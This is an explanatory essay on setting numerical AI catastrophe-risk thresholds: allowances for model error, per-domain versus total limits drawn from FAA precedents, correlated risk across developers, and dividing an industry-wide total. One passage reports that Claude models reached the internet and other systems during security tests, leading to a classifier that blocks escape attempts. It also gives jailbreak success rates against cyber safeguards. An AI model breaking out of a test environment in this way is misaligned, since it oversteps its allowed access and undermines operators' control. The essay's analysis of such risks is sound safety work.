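When a risk model gives a very low probability, most of the total risk can come from the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The total is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the model's estimate. Making the model's calculation more precise would barely change this total. A serious error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but only by 1 in a billion at most.

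This restricts how low a risk a developer can credibly claim. Stuart Russell's proposed limit on the risk of losing control of AI, one in a hundred million per year, is lower than anyone could credibly claim for a current system. If the risk were 0.1% when the analysis is wrong, meeting his limit would require the analysis to be wrong less than once in 100,000 times, a record no one has in a new field.

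Of the three figures, only the mean reflects a small chance of a serious error. A 1% chance hardly changes the median or the 95th percentile, because neither depends on how bad the worst 1% of cases are.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the failure seems. They think AI developers should do the same, but they also think current models are too opaque for strong guarantees. A developer can still limit the damage if its analysis is wrong, for example by restricting access to a model or keeping its weights private.

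### The draft with an estimate

The invented developer chooses the mean. Its seventh draft adds:

> We compare each limit with the mean of our assessors' estimate and publish the median and the 95th percentile beside it. People outside the company choose the experts. We don't drop any expert's answer or cut off the top of a range. The mean includes an allowance for the chance that our risk model is wrong, and we publish how we set that allowance.

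The allowance makes little difference to the 0.1% limit on incidents with more than 50 casualties. If there is a 1% chance of a serious error, and the risk in that case is 2%, the allowance adds 0.02 percentage points.

The limit of 0.0001% on incidents with more than 50,000 casualties is much harder to meet. If the assessors' model is right, their mean estimate is 0.00004%, which is below the limit. But they think there is a 1% chance that the model contains a serious error, and in that case they put the risk at 0.1%. This possibility adds 0.001% to the mean, which brings it to about ten times the limit.

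The developer lowers the allowance for error in two ways. It hires a second team to estimate the risk by a different method, and when the results agree, the assessors lower their estimate of the chance of a serious error to 0.1%. It also restricts access to its most capable model, which halves the risk if there is such an error to 0.05%. The allowance falls to 0.00005%, and the total of 0.00009% is just within the limit.

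## One limit for each domain, or one for all

The invented developer's seventh draft specifies which estimate must meet its limits, but three teams prepare the estimates. The biology team puts the added yearly risk of an incident with more than 50 casualties at 0.05%. The cyber team's figure is 0.04%, and the loss-of-control team's is 0.03%. Each team compares its own figure with the 0.1% limit and reports that the models pass, although the three figures add up to 0.12%.

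The developer can set a separate limit for each domain, meaning each broad kind of danger, or one limit on the sum of the risks across domains. American regulators of rocket launches have tried both.

### From three launch limits to one

A failed launch can hurt the public through falling debris, a release of toxic chemicals, or a blast wave that reaches people far from the explosion. The FAA used to limit each of these hazards separately, to 0.00003 expected casualties per launch. Its *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three hazards combined.

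The change relaxed the rule, because the three old limits added up to 90 in a million and any launch that met them also met the new limit. The FAA had based its old limits on those of the US Air Force, which conducted more than 5,000 launches under them before deciding in 2010 that a combined limit of 100 in a million wouldn't harm public safety. The FAA expected the change to spare operators 38 waiver requests over ten years, saving industry and government USD 8.3 million to USD 16.7 million.

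Three invented launches show how the two designs differ. The figures are expected casualties per million launches, and the example assumes a fourth hazard would have had the same separate limit as the others.

| Launch | Total | Limit of 30 per hazard | Limit of 100 on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hazards at 30 each | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| Debris at 80, toxic release at 5, blast at 5 | 90 | Fails | Passes |
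| Four hazards at 30 each | 120 | Passes | Fails |

The risks allowed by separate AI limits add up. If biological, cyber and loss-of-control risk each stay within 30 in a million, the total is at most 90 in a million, which is under 1 in 10,000. A fourth domain with the same limit could raise the total to 120 in a million, above 1 in 10,000. If there is no limit on the total, all four teams would still report a pass.

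Four hazards at 30 in a million each, or 120 in a million together, would pass in the FAA's practice. The agency rounds estimates to one significant figure before comparing them with the limit, so an estimate of up to 149 in a million counts as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a company that has built tools for analysing launch risk, objected that this raised the limit by about 50% over Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For the Delta II rocket, which had failed nine times in 227 launches, valid methods gave failure probabilities ranging from under 2% to over 4%.

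The FAA is right about the precision of the estimates, but rounding always resolves the uncertainty in the operator's favour. A launch with an estimate below 100 in a million never fails the test on the grounds that the true risk might be higher. An AI developer that rounded the same way could accept a risk of 0.149% under a limit of 0.1%, so a threshold should specify whether rounding is allowed.

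The FAA didn't apply the new design everywhere. For rockets that fly only once, it kept a separate limit of 1 in a million per hazard on the risk to any one person, so somebody exposed to all three hazards could face 3 in a million. It also sets separate limits for launch and reentry on orbital missions, but one limit for both on suborbital flights. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*, SpaceX asked for two limits instead of one on Starship flights that almost reach orbit. That would double the total risk those flights are allowed, even though each limit would stay the same.

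### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The launch limit adds hazards up. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from dividing a total downwards, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the certification of the Concorde in the 1960s:

1. British regulators took the chance of a severe accident to be about 1 in a million per flight-hour.
2. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems. All such hazards together should therefore stay below 1 in 10 million.
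3. They found it "onerous and somewhat impractical" to analyse every hazard and show that the total stayed below that figure.
4. They assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 system failures that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share, or 1 in a billion.

The arithmetic is 0.000001 × 0.1 / 100. Its weakest part is the assumption that an airplane has 100 such possible failures. If an airplane had 300, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be three times as high as the regulators intended, and an engineer who checked the failures one at a time wouldn't discover this.

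Aviation can use a rough division for two reasons that don't apply to AI. Its regulators have decades of flights to learn from, and the FAA keeps the old values because service experience has shown the resulting safety to be acceptable. Regulators also don't rely on the number alone, since the rules require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The FAA adds that the values aren't its goals for accident rates.

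A developer that divides a limit among scenarios should therefore keep checking that the shares add up to the limit. Suppose it splits 0.1% equally among 20 scenarios, giving each 0.005%, and its assessors then find ten more. If the new scenarios get the same share, the allowed total rises to 0.15%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the developer has to cut every share to about 0.0033%.

### Why developers separate the domains

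Separate limits suit the way people estimate risk in each domain. Cyber assessors have records of past losses and can test models on simulated networks, while data on biological attacks is scarce. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm. Separate limits also make it clear which experts are responsible for which estimate, since a virologist can't check the cyber team's work.

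Setting a separate limit for each domain also makes it clearer what to do when a limit is exceeded. If the estimate of biological risk is over its limit, the developer knows it needs better safeguards against biological misuse. If only the total is over its limit, each of the three domain teams may argue that another team should act.

To derive capability thresholds from risk limits, developers also need a separate limit for each domain. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, for example, covers models that can automate complete cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Deriving such a threshold requires knowing how much cyber risk is acceptable, which a limit on total risk doesn't specify.

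A developer can also meet a single limit on total risk more easily by lowering whichever estimate is hardest to check. If the cyber estimate is based on data and the loss-of-control estimate on judgement, a developer that needs to cut 0.02 points from its total will be tempted to lower the loss-of-control estimate.

### What a total adds

The strongest argument for a limit on total risk is that people bear the combined risk from all domains. A death is just as bad when the domain that caused it was within its limit. Separate limits also allow more risk whenever someone adds or splits a domain. A developer that divided cyber risk into fraud, ransomware and attacks on infrastructure, and gave each the old cyber limit, would triple its allowance for cyber risk.

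A single limit on total risk lets a developer reduce risk where that is cheapest. If USD 20 million would remove either 0.01 points of biological risk or 0.03 points of cyber risk, a developer that is 0.01 points over a separate biological limit has to choose the smaller reduction. Under a total limit, it could choose the larger one. Koessler and colleagues list the consistent allocation of safety resources among the advantages of risk thresholds. Separate limits lose part of that advantage unless whoever sets them takes the costs into account.

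These trade-offs depend on accurate estimates, though. If the cyber risk doesn't actually fall, the developer has left the biological risk in place and gained nothing. That is a good reason to set both a limit for each domain, which reduces the damage from one bad estimate, and a limit on the total. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act already requires the remaining risk from systems it classes as high-risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. It doesn't give a number for either.

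### A domain without a limit

The other advantage of a total is that calculating it requires a figure for every domain, whereas a set of separate limits can omit a domain.

Anthropic's policy has such a gap in its cyber category, which was never finished. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version said only that cyber operations required "significant investigation". Version 2.2 described destructive cyberattacks that could pose serious risks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped the category without settling either. The change therefore removed no working limit.

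The gap on cyber seems to remain. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and the changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyber.

A domain without a formal limit can still have safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for approved security professionals, each with its own checks. Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded in the most restricted tier, and 34 succeeded in the next, which is for teams that run authorised attacks on systems to test them.

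CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests. The company blamed a misconfigured outside test environment, paused external cyber testing for several weeks and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape.

Anthropic has not published a level of cyber risk at which it has to act. Loosening the restrictions for verified defenders may be a good decision, since they find and fix flaws, but nobody can check it against a limit. A reader who knew only that the company's models met its thresholds for weapons and AI research would know nothing about the models' cyber risk.

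### Events that belong to two domains

A developer that adds up risk estimates across domains has to avoid counting the same event twice. For example, a model that breaks into outside systems during a test, as in the July incidents, has done something like a cyberattack and has also gone beyond what its operators intended. A cyber team and a loss-of-control team could both reasonably include a deadly version of this in their estimates.

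For two domains, the chance of an event in at least one of them is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose 0.02 percentage points of the invented developer's cyber risk come from events also counted in its loss-of-control figure. The combined risk for the two domains is then 0.04% + 0.03% − 0.02% = 0.05%, and the total with biology is 0.10% instead of 0.12%.

A developer has a reason to exaggerate the overlap, because a larger overlap lowers the combined risk. But the overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two figures, so the combined risk here must be between 0.04% and 0.07%.

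Independent risks overlap too, but by much less. Anterola and colleagues use the formula 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for an attacker who can enter a network by phishing or through a software flaw. If the routes work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 44% rather than 50%, because sometimes both work. For independent risks of 0.04% and 0.03%, the overlap is only about 1 in 8 million. The developer's overlap is large because two teams are describing the same events.

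Automated AI research needs different treatment because it mostly causes harm by making other dangers worse. Of these dangers, Anterola and colleagues mention loss of control and concentration of power. A developer that gave AI research its own risk figure and added it to the total would count many deaths twice, because the loss-of-control figure already includes them. It is better to include the effect of faster research in the estimates for the domains it affects, and to keep a separate capability threshold for AI research.

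Dividing risk into domains can also leave events out. If one attack shut down a hospital's computers and released a toxic gas nearby, with 30 casualties from each, the incident would have 60 casualties, but a team counting only those in its own domain would not reach a threshold of 50. Shared causes are easy to miss as well. If thieves copied a model's weights, the risk would rise in every domain, yet each team might assume that another had accounted for it. FAA guidance has aircraft engineers look separately at outside events that could damage several systems at once, such as fires, bird strikes and burst tires. Theft of the weights deserves similar separate study.

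### A reserve for risks nobody listed

Even a careful total covers only the risks that someone has listed. The FAA's launch limit covers three named hazards, and the agency decides about any others case by case. ACTA pointed out that the reentry limit also does not cover vehicles that fail their health check in orbit and later fall uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, but explained that the law lets it license only purposeful reentries.

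Blue Origin, a rocket company, wanted the FAA to leave toxic release out of the total risk for reentry, because most of the propellant is gone by then. The FAA kept it in because it knew of plans to land vehicles with a large load of highly toxic propellant still on board. Similarly, an AI risk domain that adds almost nothing to the total today is worth keeping in it, because it could add more later.

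Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for AI systems that equals the sum of separate budgets for datasets, hardware and models. They acknowledge that other sources of risk, such as external tools, human oversight and interactions among AI systems, may need components of their own. But the three budgets already use up the total, so adding a component would mean raising the total or shrinking the other budgets. A reserve, meaning a part of the limit that no listed risk may use, leaves room for new components.

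Nobody can reliably calculate how big the reserve should be, because it covers dangers that nobody has thought of. One rough guide is the share of the developer's past near misses that came from scenarios missing from its list. If 4 of last year's 20 serious near misses did, a reserve of about a fifth is a reasonable start. Near misses may be a poor guide to catastrophes, but without a reserve the developer is assuming that its list is complete.

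The reserve shouldn't duplicate the seventh draft's allowance for error. A missing scenario is an error in the risk model, so both would cover it. The developer now limits the allowance to mistakes about listed scenarios and uses the reserve for everything else.

### The draft with a total

The invented developer combines a total with ceilings for each domain. Its eighth draft adds:

> Each yearly limit applies to the total risk from all domains: biological and chemical, cyber, and loss of control. We don't round estimates before comparing them with a limit. Listed scenarios, including the allowance for error, may use at most four fifths of each limit. The rest is a reserve for unlisted risks. No domain may use more than two fifths of a limit. A scenario that belongs to several domains counts in full in each domain's figure, but only once in the total. Adding a domain doesn't raise the limit.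 If we have no estimate for a domain, we can't claim to meet the limit.

The domain ceilings add up to more than four fifths, so the developer can move some risk between domains, but the domains can't all reach their ceilings at once unless their scenarios overlap.

The models that all three teams had passed now fail. Their biological risk is 0.05%, above the 0.04% ceiling, and their total risk is 0.10%, above the 0.08% allowed for listed scenarios. The developer strengthens its filters until the biological risk falls to 0.02%, which brings the total to 0.07%.

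The limit on incidents with more than 50,000 casualties also becomes harder to meet. The developer's last estimate was 0.00009%, which is within the old limit of 0.0001% but over the 0.00008% now available. The developer again restricts access to its most capable model, which lowers the risk from 0.05% to 0.03% if its analysis is wrong. The chance of such an error is 0.1%, so the allowance for it falls from 0.00005% to 0.00003%, and the total estimate falls to 0.00007%.

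## From each developer's limit to the total risk

The invented developer's eighth draft adds up the risks from one company, but the public bears the risks from all of them. Suppose that five developers each make four releases a year and keep the risk of disaster from each release at 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If either all twenty releases would cause a disaster or none would, the chance is 0.1%. All five companies meet the same limit in both cases, but the total risk differs by a factor of about 20.

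### Shared flaws

Real releases probably fall somewhere in between. A simple model assumes that a fraction c of each release's risk p comes from one cause common to all n releases, and that the rest is independent. For small risks, the chance of at least one disaster is then about

p × (c + n(1 − c))

For twenty releases at 0.1% each, this gives:

| Share of risk from the common cause | Total yearly risk |
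|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| All | 0.1% |

Even if half of the risk comes from a common cause, the total is about ten times the limit on one release. A developer who argues that correlation keeps the total low therefore has to show that nearly all of the risk is shared.

Some of the risk is surely shared between developers, because they train their models in similar ways. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) that works against one company's system and then against similar systems at other companies before any of them has finished an internal review. Businesses that build products on these models share the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on AI insurance by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, says that over 80% of deployments use models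 from three providers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents built on a few similar models will have the same security holes and fail in the same ways.

When failures are correlated, disasters are rarer but larger. In the example above, the expected number of failures is 0.02 a year whether or not the releases are linked. Suppose each failure causes 3,000 casualties. If the failures are independent, a year with more than 50,000 casualties would need at least 17 of them, which is practically impossible. If all twenty releases always fail together, there is a 0.1% chance each year of 60,000 casualties. None of the five companies would notice this in its own estimates, because its four releases would cause only 12,000 casualties.

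Nuclear sites with several reactors have the same problem. In March 2011, one tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A limit on core damage per reactor-year doesn't account for three meltdowns from one cause.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study the same effect in finance, where regulators usually assume that one firm's trouble is specific to that firm. They show mathematically that if many AI agents run on one underlying model, the average loss in the worst cases has a minimum that doesn't shrink as more agents are added. The paper is preliminary and its parameters are illustrative, but they conclude that policy should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

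That advice suits disasters from which a society can recover, because many small failures are easier to handle than one large one. It can be wrong for extinction. If any single failure would kill everyone, twenty independent risks of 0.1% are about twenty times worse than one shared risk of 0.1%.

### Racing and combined use

Competition, among other effects, can push the total above the sum of the separate risks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a race can leave every company investing less in safety than it would like, while their relative positions stay about the same. In the simplified race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if an opponent had done so in the previous round. Raising players' own risk had a weaker and statistically uncertain effect. A game can't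 measure how strongly real companies react to each other, but it gives some reason to doubt that one developer's risk stays fixed when another enters.

In a hypothetical example, five developers each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, and a sixth joins them with the same risk. If the other five change nothing, the total rises by 1 in 50,000. If the added competition leads all six to test less, and this raises each one's risk by a fifth, the total rises by 2.2 in 50,000, more than twice the newcomer's own estimate.

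People can also combine models from different companies. Suppose an attack has two stages, and an attacker without AI has a 2% chance of completing each, so the whole attack succeeds 0.04% of the time. One company's model raises the chance for the first stage to 20%, and another's does the same for the second. Using either model alone raises the whole attack's chance of success to 0.4%, an increase of 0.36 percentage points. Using both raises it to 4%, an increase of 3.96 points, which is 5.5 times the sum of the separate increases.

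If assessors tested the two models separately, both would meet the invented developer's limit of 1 point per attempt. Under its fifth draft, the developer must count what people could do by combining its models with others', so it counts the 3.6 points that its model adds when the other is available. If the other company counts the same way, the two figures add up to 7.2 points, nearly double the real increase. For a single company's policy, overstating the risk is the safer error. A regulator adding up the industry's risk could split the joint effect equally and assign 1.98 points to each model.

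### When one more developer hardly matters

Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe in the same month, and each considers one point acceptable. If the risks are independent, together they add about 9.6 points. When a threshold limits how much or how fast each company may increase the risk, the total increase it allows grows with the number of companies that use it.

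However, an extra developer doesn't always add its full share to the total risk. Suppose several developers are trying to build superintelligence. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and the first to succeed decides the outcome for everybody. The first system has a 10% chance of being safe, and if it isn't, everyone dies.

| Developers | Chance that anyone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
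|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds little because someone else would almost certainly have built the system anyway. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it.

Each of the three developers can argue that it adds only 2.88 points, since each can count itself as the last to join the other two. These increases add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 of the 89.28 points unassigned. A fairer method is to average each developer's contribution over every order in which the three could have entered. Because the developers are identical, each is then responsible for a third of the total, or 29.76 points.

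Simple addition is nearly exact when risks are small. If five developers each have an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total is 1 in 10,000 and the overlap is only about 4 in a billion. Overdetermination matters only when the separate risks reach tens of percent, so a developer who relies on it is conceding that the industry's total risk is far above any limit discussed so far. The argument may still be a reason for that developer not to stop alone, but it is also a strong reason for all of them to stop together, which would remove all 89 percentage points.

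Even the 2.88-point increase assumes that the other two developers don't react to the third one's entry. If that entry makes all three hurry, and the chance of a safe system falls from 10% to 5%, the risk of catastrophe rises to 94.24% and the third developer has added 7.84 points.

### Working backwards from a total

A regulator can start from the other end by fixing the total and dividing it. Suppose a government decides that frontier AI as a whole may carry a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year of an incident with more than 50 casualties. With equal shares and four releases a year, the limits are:

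| Developers | Limit per developer-year | Limit per release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

The invented developer's own limit for such incidents, 0.1% a year, is 50 times its share of this total.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so if the developers' shares add up to 1 in 10,000, the total risk is at most 1 in 10,000. The regulator doesn't need to know how strongly the risks are linked, because correlation only makes the rule stricter than necessary. The limit holds only if each developer's estimate includes the risks from racing and combined use, and it doesn't cap how large a simultaneous failure could be.

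When a sixth developer arrives, the other five each have to cut their risk by a sixth, or the total rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. This may be impossible for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A regulator could avoid late cuts by dividing the total by eight from the start and reserving three shares for newcomers. Each of the five would then start with a limit of 1 in 80,000.

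Developers outside the regulator's reach also use up part of the total. If a foreign company carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, the five domestic ones have to share what is left, at 1 in 100,000 each. If the foreign company carries 1 in 5,000, it already exceeds the total. The regulator then has to negotiate with the other country, accept a higher total, or keep domestic limits that can't achieve their stated purpose by themselves.

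### Five ways to divide it

Equal shares are only one way to divide a total:

| Method | Fairness | Incentive it creates | What an enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A start-up gets as much as a giant | Split into several companies, keep newcomers out | A list of who counts as a developer |
| Shares by usage | Follows the benefits people get | Grow in order to be allowed more risk | Audited usage figures |
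| Common floor | Same minimum standard for everyone | No reason to slow down when others enter | A shared test, but no total |
| Tradeable shares | Depends on who gets the first shares | Cut risk where it is cheapest, or understate it and sell | Estimates reliable enough to trade |
| First come, first served | Favours whoever is ahead | Race to release | A running total and the power to refuse |

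Dividing the total risk by usage seems reasonable for misuse, because more users mean more potential attackers. If five developers have 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5% of the market, the largest could carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the two smallest 1 in 200,000 each. But this method doesn't work for loss of control. A small company with a powerful model that only its own staff use might be the most dangerous of the five, yet its share for that model would be close to zero, or zero if the regulator counted only outside customers.

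A common floor is a minimum standard that every company must meet. Anterola and colleagues propose one, together with a shared way of measuring, because developers' thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't compare them. For example, a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk without reaching Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which depends on additional expected harm rather than on what the model can do. A floor would prevent companies from gaining an advantage by using weaker definitions. But it wouldn't limit the total risk, because ten companies exactly at the floor would pose about twice the risk of five.

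Tradeable shares of the total risk reduce risk at the lowest cost. If one developer can halve its risk for USD 5 million and another would have to spend USD 50 million, the second can pay the first to make the cut, and the total stays the same. American power plants have traded sulphur dioxide permits this way. That market works because instruments in the smokestacks measure emissions. Nobody can measure a developer's probability of catastrophe, so a company could lower its estimate without lowering its risk and sell the share this frees up.

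First come, first served is the simplest rule to run and probably the worst. A regulator would approve releases until the year's total risk allowance was used up. Alaska's halibut fishery once had a single catch limit for all boats, and they raced until the season shrank to a few days a year. In 1995 the government gave them individual quotas. AI developers would have the same reason to hurry, which would leave less time for testing.

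If a regulator can refuse releases, equal shares of the total risk limit, with some held back for newcomers, seem best because a developer can't enlarge its share by growing or moving faster. The regulator would need to treat companies under common ownership as one developer. Where no such regulator exists, a common floor is better because companies can adopt it without agreeing on how to divide the total.

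### Limits that radiation and bank regulators share out

Radiation protection has the clearest precedent for dividing a total limit among sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources together, excluding medical treatment and natural background radiation. It also recommends a lower "constraint" for each source, so that somebody exposed to several stays within the limit. British rules allow at most 0.3 millisieverts a year from any one new source and 0.5 from any one site, so two new plants on the same site can't both use their full 0.3.

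Regulators can make this division without an exact count of sources because they can assume that few people live close to more than two or three, and they can measure what each source releases. Neither condition holds for catastrophic AI risk. A pandemic or a rogue system could reach everyone, whichever developer it came from. It is still useful to set the limit for one source well below the total before anyone knows how many sources there will be.

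Bank regulation is a looser precedent, but there is a proposal to apply it to AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital, with an extra amount for banks whose failure would threaten the whole system and another that regulators can raise when lending grows too fast. Mehta proposes similar buffers for the AI systems that companies use internally. Instead of capital, a company would have to provide more testing time, more independent audits and tighter controls. A model's requirement would depend partly on its "effective compute-at-risk":

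ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is how many people and systems it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1. Companies with a larger overall footprint would face stricter requirements, and all requirements would tighten when the leading companies' combined footprint grew quickly.

Under this scheme, a developer's obligations can rise because of what its competitors do, as they would under a shared total. But the scheme has no ceiling, and its baseline partly moves, because Mehta scales autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If every company's models doubled their reach, R would stay the same, and only growth in computing power would raise it. He presents the scheme as a voluntary pilot and acknowledges that neither of the two American agencies he suggests as coordinators has the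 authority to enforce it.

A bank's capital also absorbs losses after they happen, which no AI buffer can do. Nagaraj and Lee see no equivalent for AI agents and conclude that nothing can replace prevention when a harm is irreversible. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, which would at least pool the cost of disasters that money can repair. Members would have a reason to check each other's safeguards, since each would help pay for the others' failures.

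Basel III's division of labour may be its easiest part to copy. An international committee writes the standards and national supervisors apply them, so the system works without a global regulator.

### What developers say about one another

The companies already accept that the total matters. Anthropic writes in its current policy that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The policy recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor only if overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Checking that condition would require estimating the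 industry's total risk with and without the change.

None of these statements contains a number for the total risk. In its table, Anthropic asks developers for "a strong argument" that their systems won't lead to catastrophe, and it expects that outside bodies would have to judge whether an argument is strong enough. It also notes that companies following a credible joint regime wouldn't need to treat each other as potential thieves of their models' weights, so they could meet a given limit with less security.

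Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in November 2026 and called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they understand and can monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki didn't propose a value or a date. This capability threshold would apply to all developers and limit how capable each model is, but not how many companies build one or how they use it.

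The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is weaker still as a joint limit. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of controls and audits inside each company, with no penalties and no agency to supervise them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signers have promised to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord also commits them to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss a limit on total risk. A private agreement to restrict what they sell could break antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

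Researchers haven't filled this gap either. The risk budgets in Campos et al. and in Banerjee and Raju cover one developer's capabilities or one system's components. Touzet et al. come closer with a system in which regulators compare each developer's risk estimates with a limit society sets in advance, but they leave that limit to policymakers and don't divide it among companies.

### The draft with a share

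The invented developer can't set a total for its competitors. It can publish the total that its own limits imply if the others copy them. Its ninth draft adds:

> We set our yearly limits by dividing an industry total equally among the developers on our published list, currently five. The total is 0.5% for incidents with more than 50 casualties and 0.0005% for incidents with more than 50,000. When a developer joins the list, our limits fall within six months. They don't rise if a developer leaves, exceeds its share or doesn't use all of it. If one flaw could make our models and other companies' models fail together, we count all the casualties as one incident.

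If all five companies were at their limits, the total risk would be 0.5% a year, or about one incident with more than 50 casualties every 200 years. The government in the earlier example wanted a total 50 times lower. The developer may find its own figure hard to defend in public, but readers can now see it.

The last sentence of the draft fixes the omission that hid the 60,000 casualties, but the developer will need to ask its competitors which training methods and safeguards they share.

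Suppose a sixth company joins the list. The developer's limit for incidents with more than 50 casualties falls from 0.1% to about 0.083%, and listed scenarios may account for four fifths of that, or 0.067%. Its last estimate for those scenarios was 0.07%, which is now over the limit, so it has six months to reduce the risk even though its models haven't changed.

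## Writing out a full threshold and checking someone else's

After nine drafts, the invented developer's policy is a pile of amendments that an outsider would struggle to apply. Its tenth draft puts them into one text:

> 1. In any 12 months, training and using our models must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or more than 0.0001 points to the risk of one that kills or seriously injures more than 50,000.
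> 2. Internal use counts. Later harm counts towards the 12 months of training or use that caused it. If we take a step that we can't reliably reverse, or somebody steals a model's weights, all the resulting risk counts at once.
> 3. We measure the increase over a world with no AI models newer than 2023, and we never change that date. We include harm that people could cause by combining our models with other developers' models.
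> 4. The mean estimate of experts chosen by outsiders must meet each limit. It includes an allowance for mistakes in our risk model, and we don't round it. We also publish the median and the 95th percentile.
> 5. Each limit covers all domains together. Listed scenarios may account for up to four fifths of it, and any one domain for up to two fifths.
> 6. Our models must not add more than 1 percentage point to the chance that a misuse attempt causes more than 50 casualties, or more than 0.001 points to the chance that it causes more than 50,000.
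> 7. Our yearly limits are a fifth of an industry total of 0.5% and 0.0005%, because our published list has five developers. The limits fall when another developer joins the list.
> 8. If an estimate exceeds a limit, we tell our board and an outside auditor before the next release. If we go ahead anyway, we publish the estimate and our reasons.

Clause 8 is new. The earlier drafts set limits but didn't require the developer to do anything after exceeding one. As Koessler and colleagues advise, the clause requires an explanation instead of banning the release.

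### What each part does

The table gives the reason for each part and an example of what happens if the developer changes only that part.

| Part | Reason | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Anyone can count casualties | Count only deaths | With three serious injuries per death, an incident needs about 200 casualties to count |
| Per developer | Splitting or renaming releases gains nothing | Per release, with four a year | Allowed risk rises from 0.1% to 0.4% a year |
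| Any 12 months | Every year has to be safe enough | 0.5% over five years | One bad year could use the whole 0.5% |
| Baseline fixed at 2023 | Small increases add up | Compare with the previous model | Ten yearly releases could add 1 point instead of 0.1 |
| Extra limit per attempt | It holds even if assessors expect no attempts | Remove it | If assessors expect one attempt in 1,000 years, every attempt could succeed |
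| Mean estimate | It reflects small chances of a serious mistake | Use the median | A 1% chance that the true risk is 2% no longer adds 0.02 points |
| All domains together | People bear the sum | 0.1% for each of three domains | Allowed risk rises to 0.3% a year |
| A fifth of a total | Readers can see what five companies impose together | Keep 0.1% however many join | Ten developers could impose about 1% a year instead of 0.5% |

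A regulator might want something shorter. This invented threshold fits most of the same parts into one sentence:

> The yearly probability that one developer's deployed models cause an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below 1 in 50,000. This probability is the mean estimate, summed over all domains, relative to a world without general-purpose AI.

The word "deployed" leaves out models that only the developer's staff use. The sentence also leaves open whether a death three years later counts.

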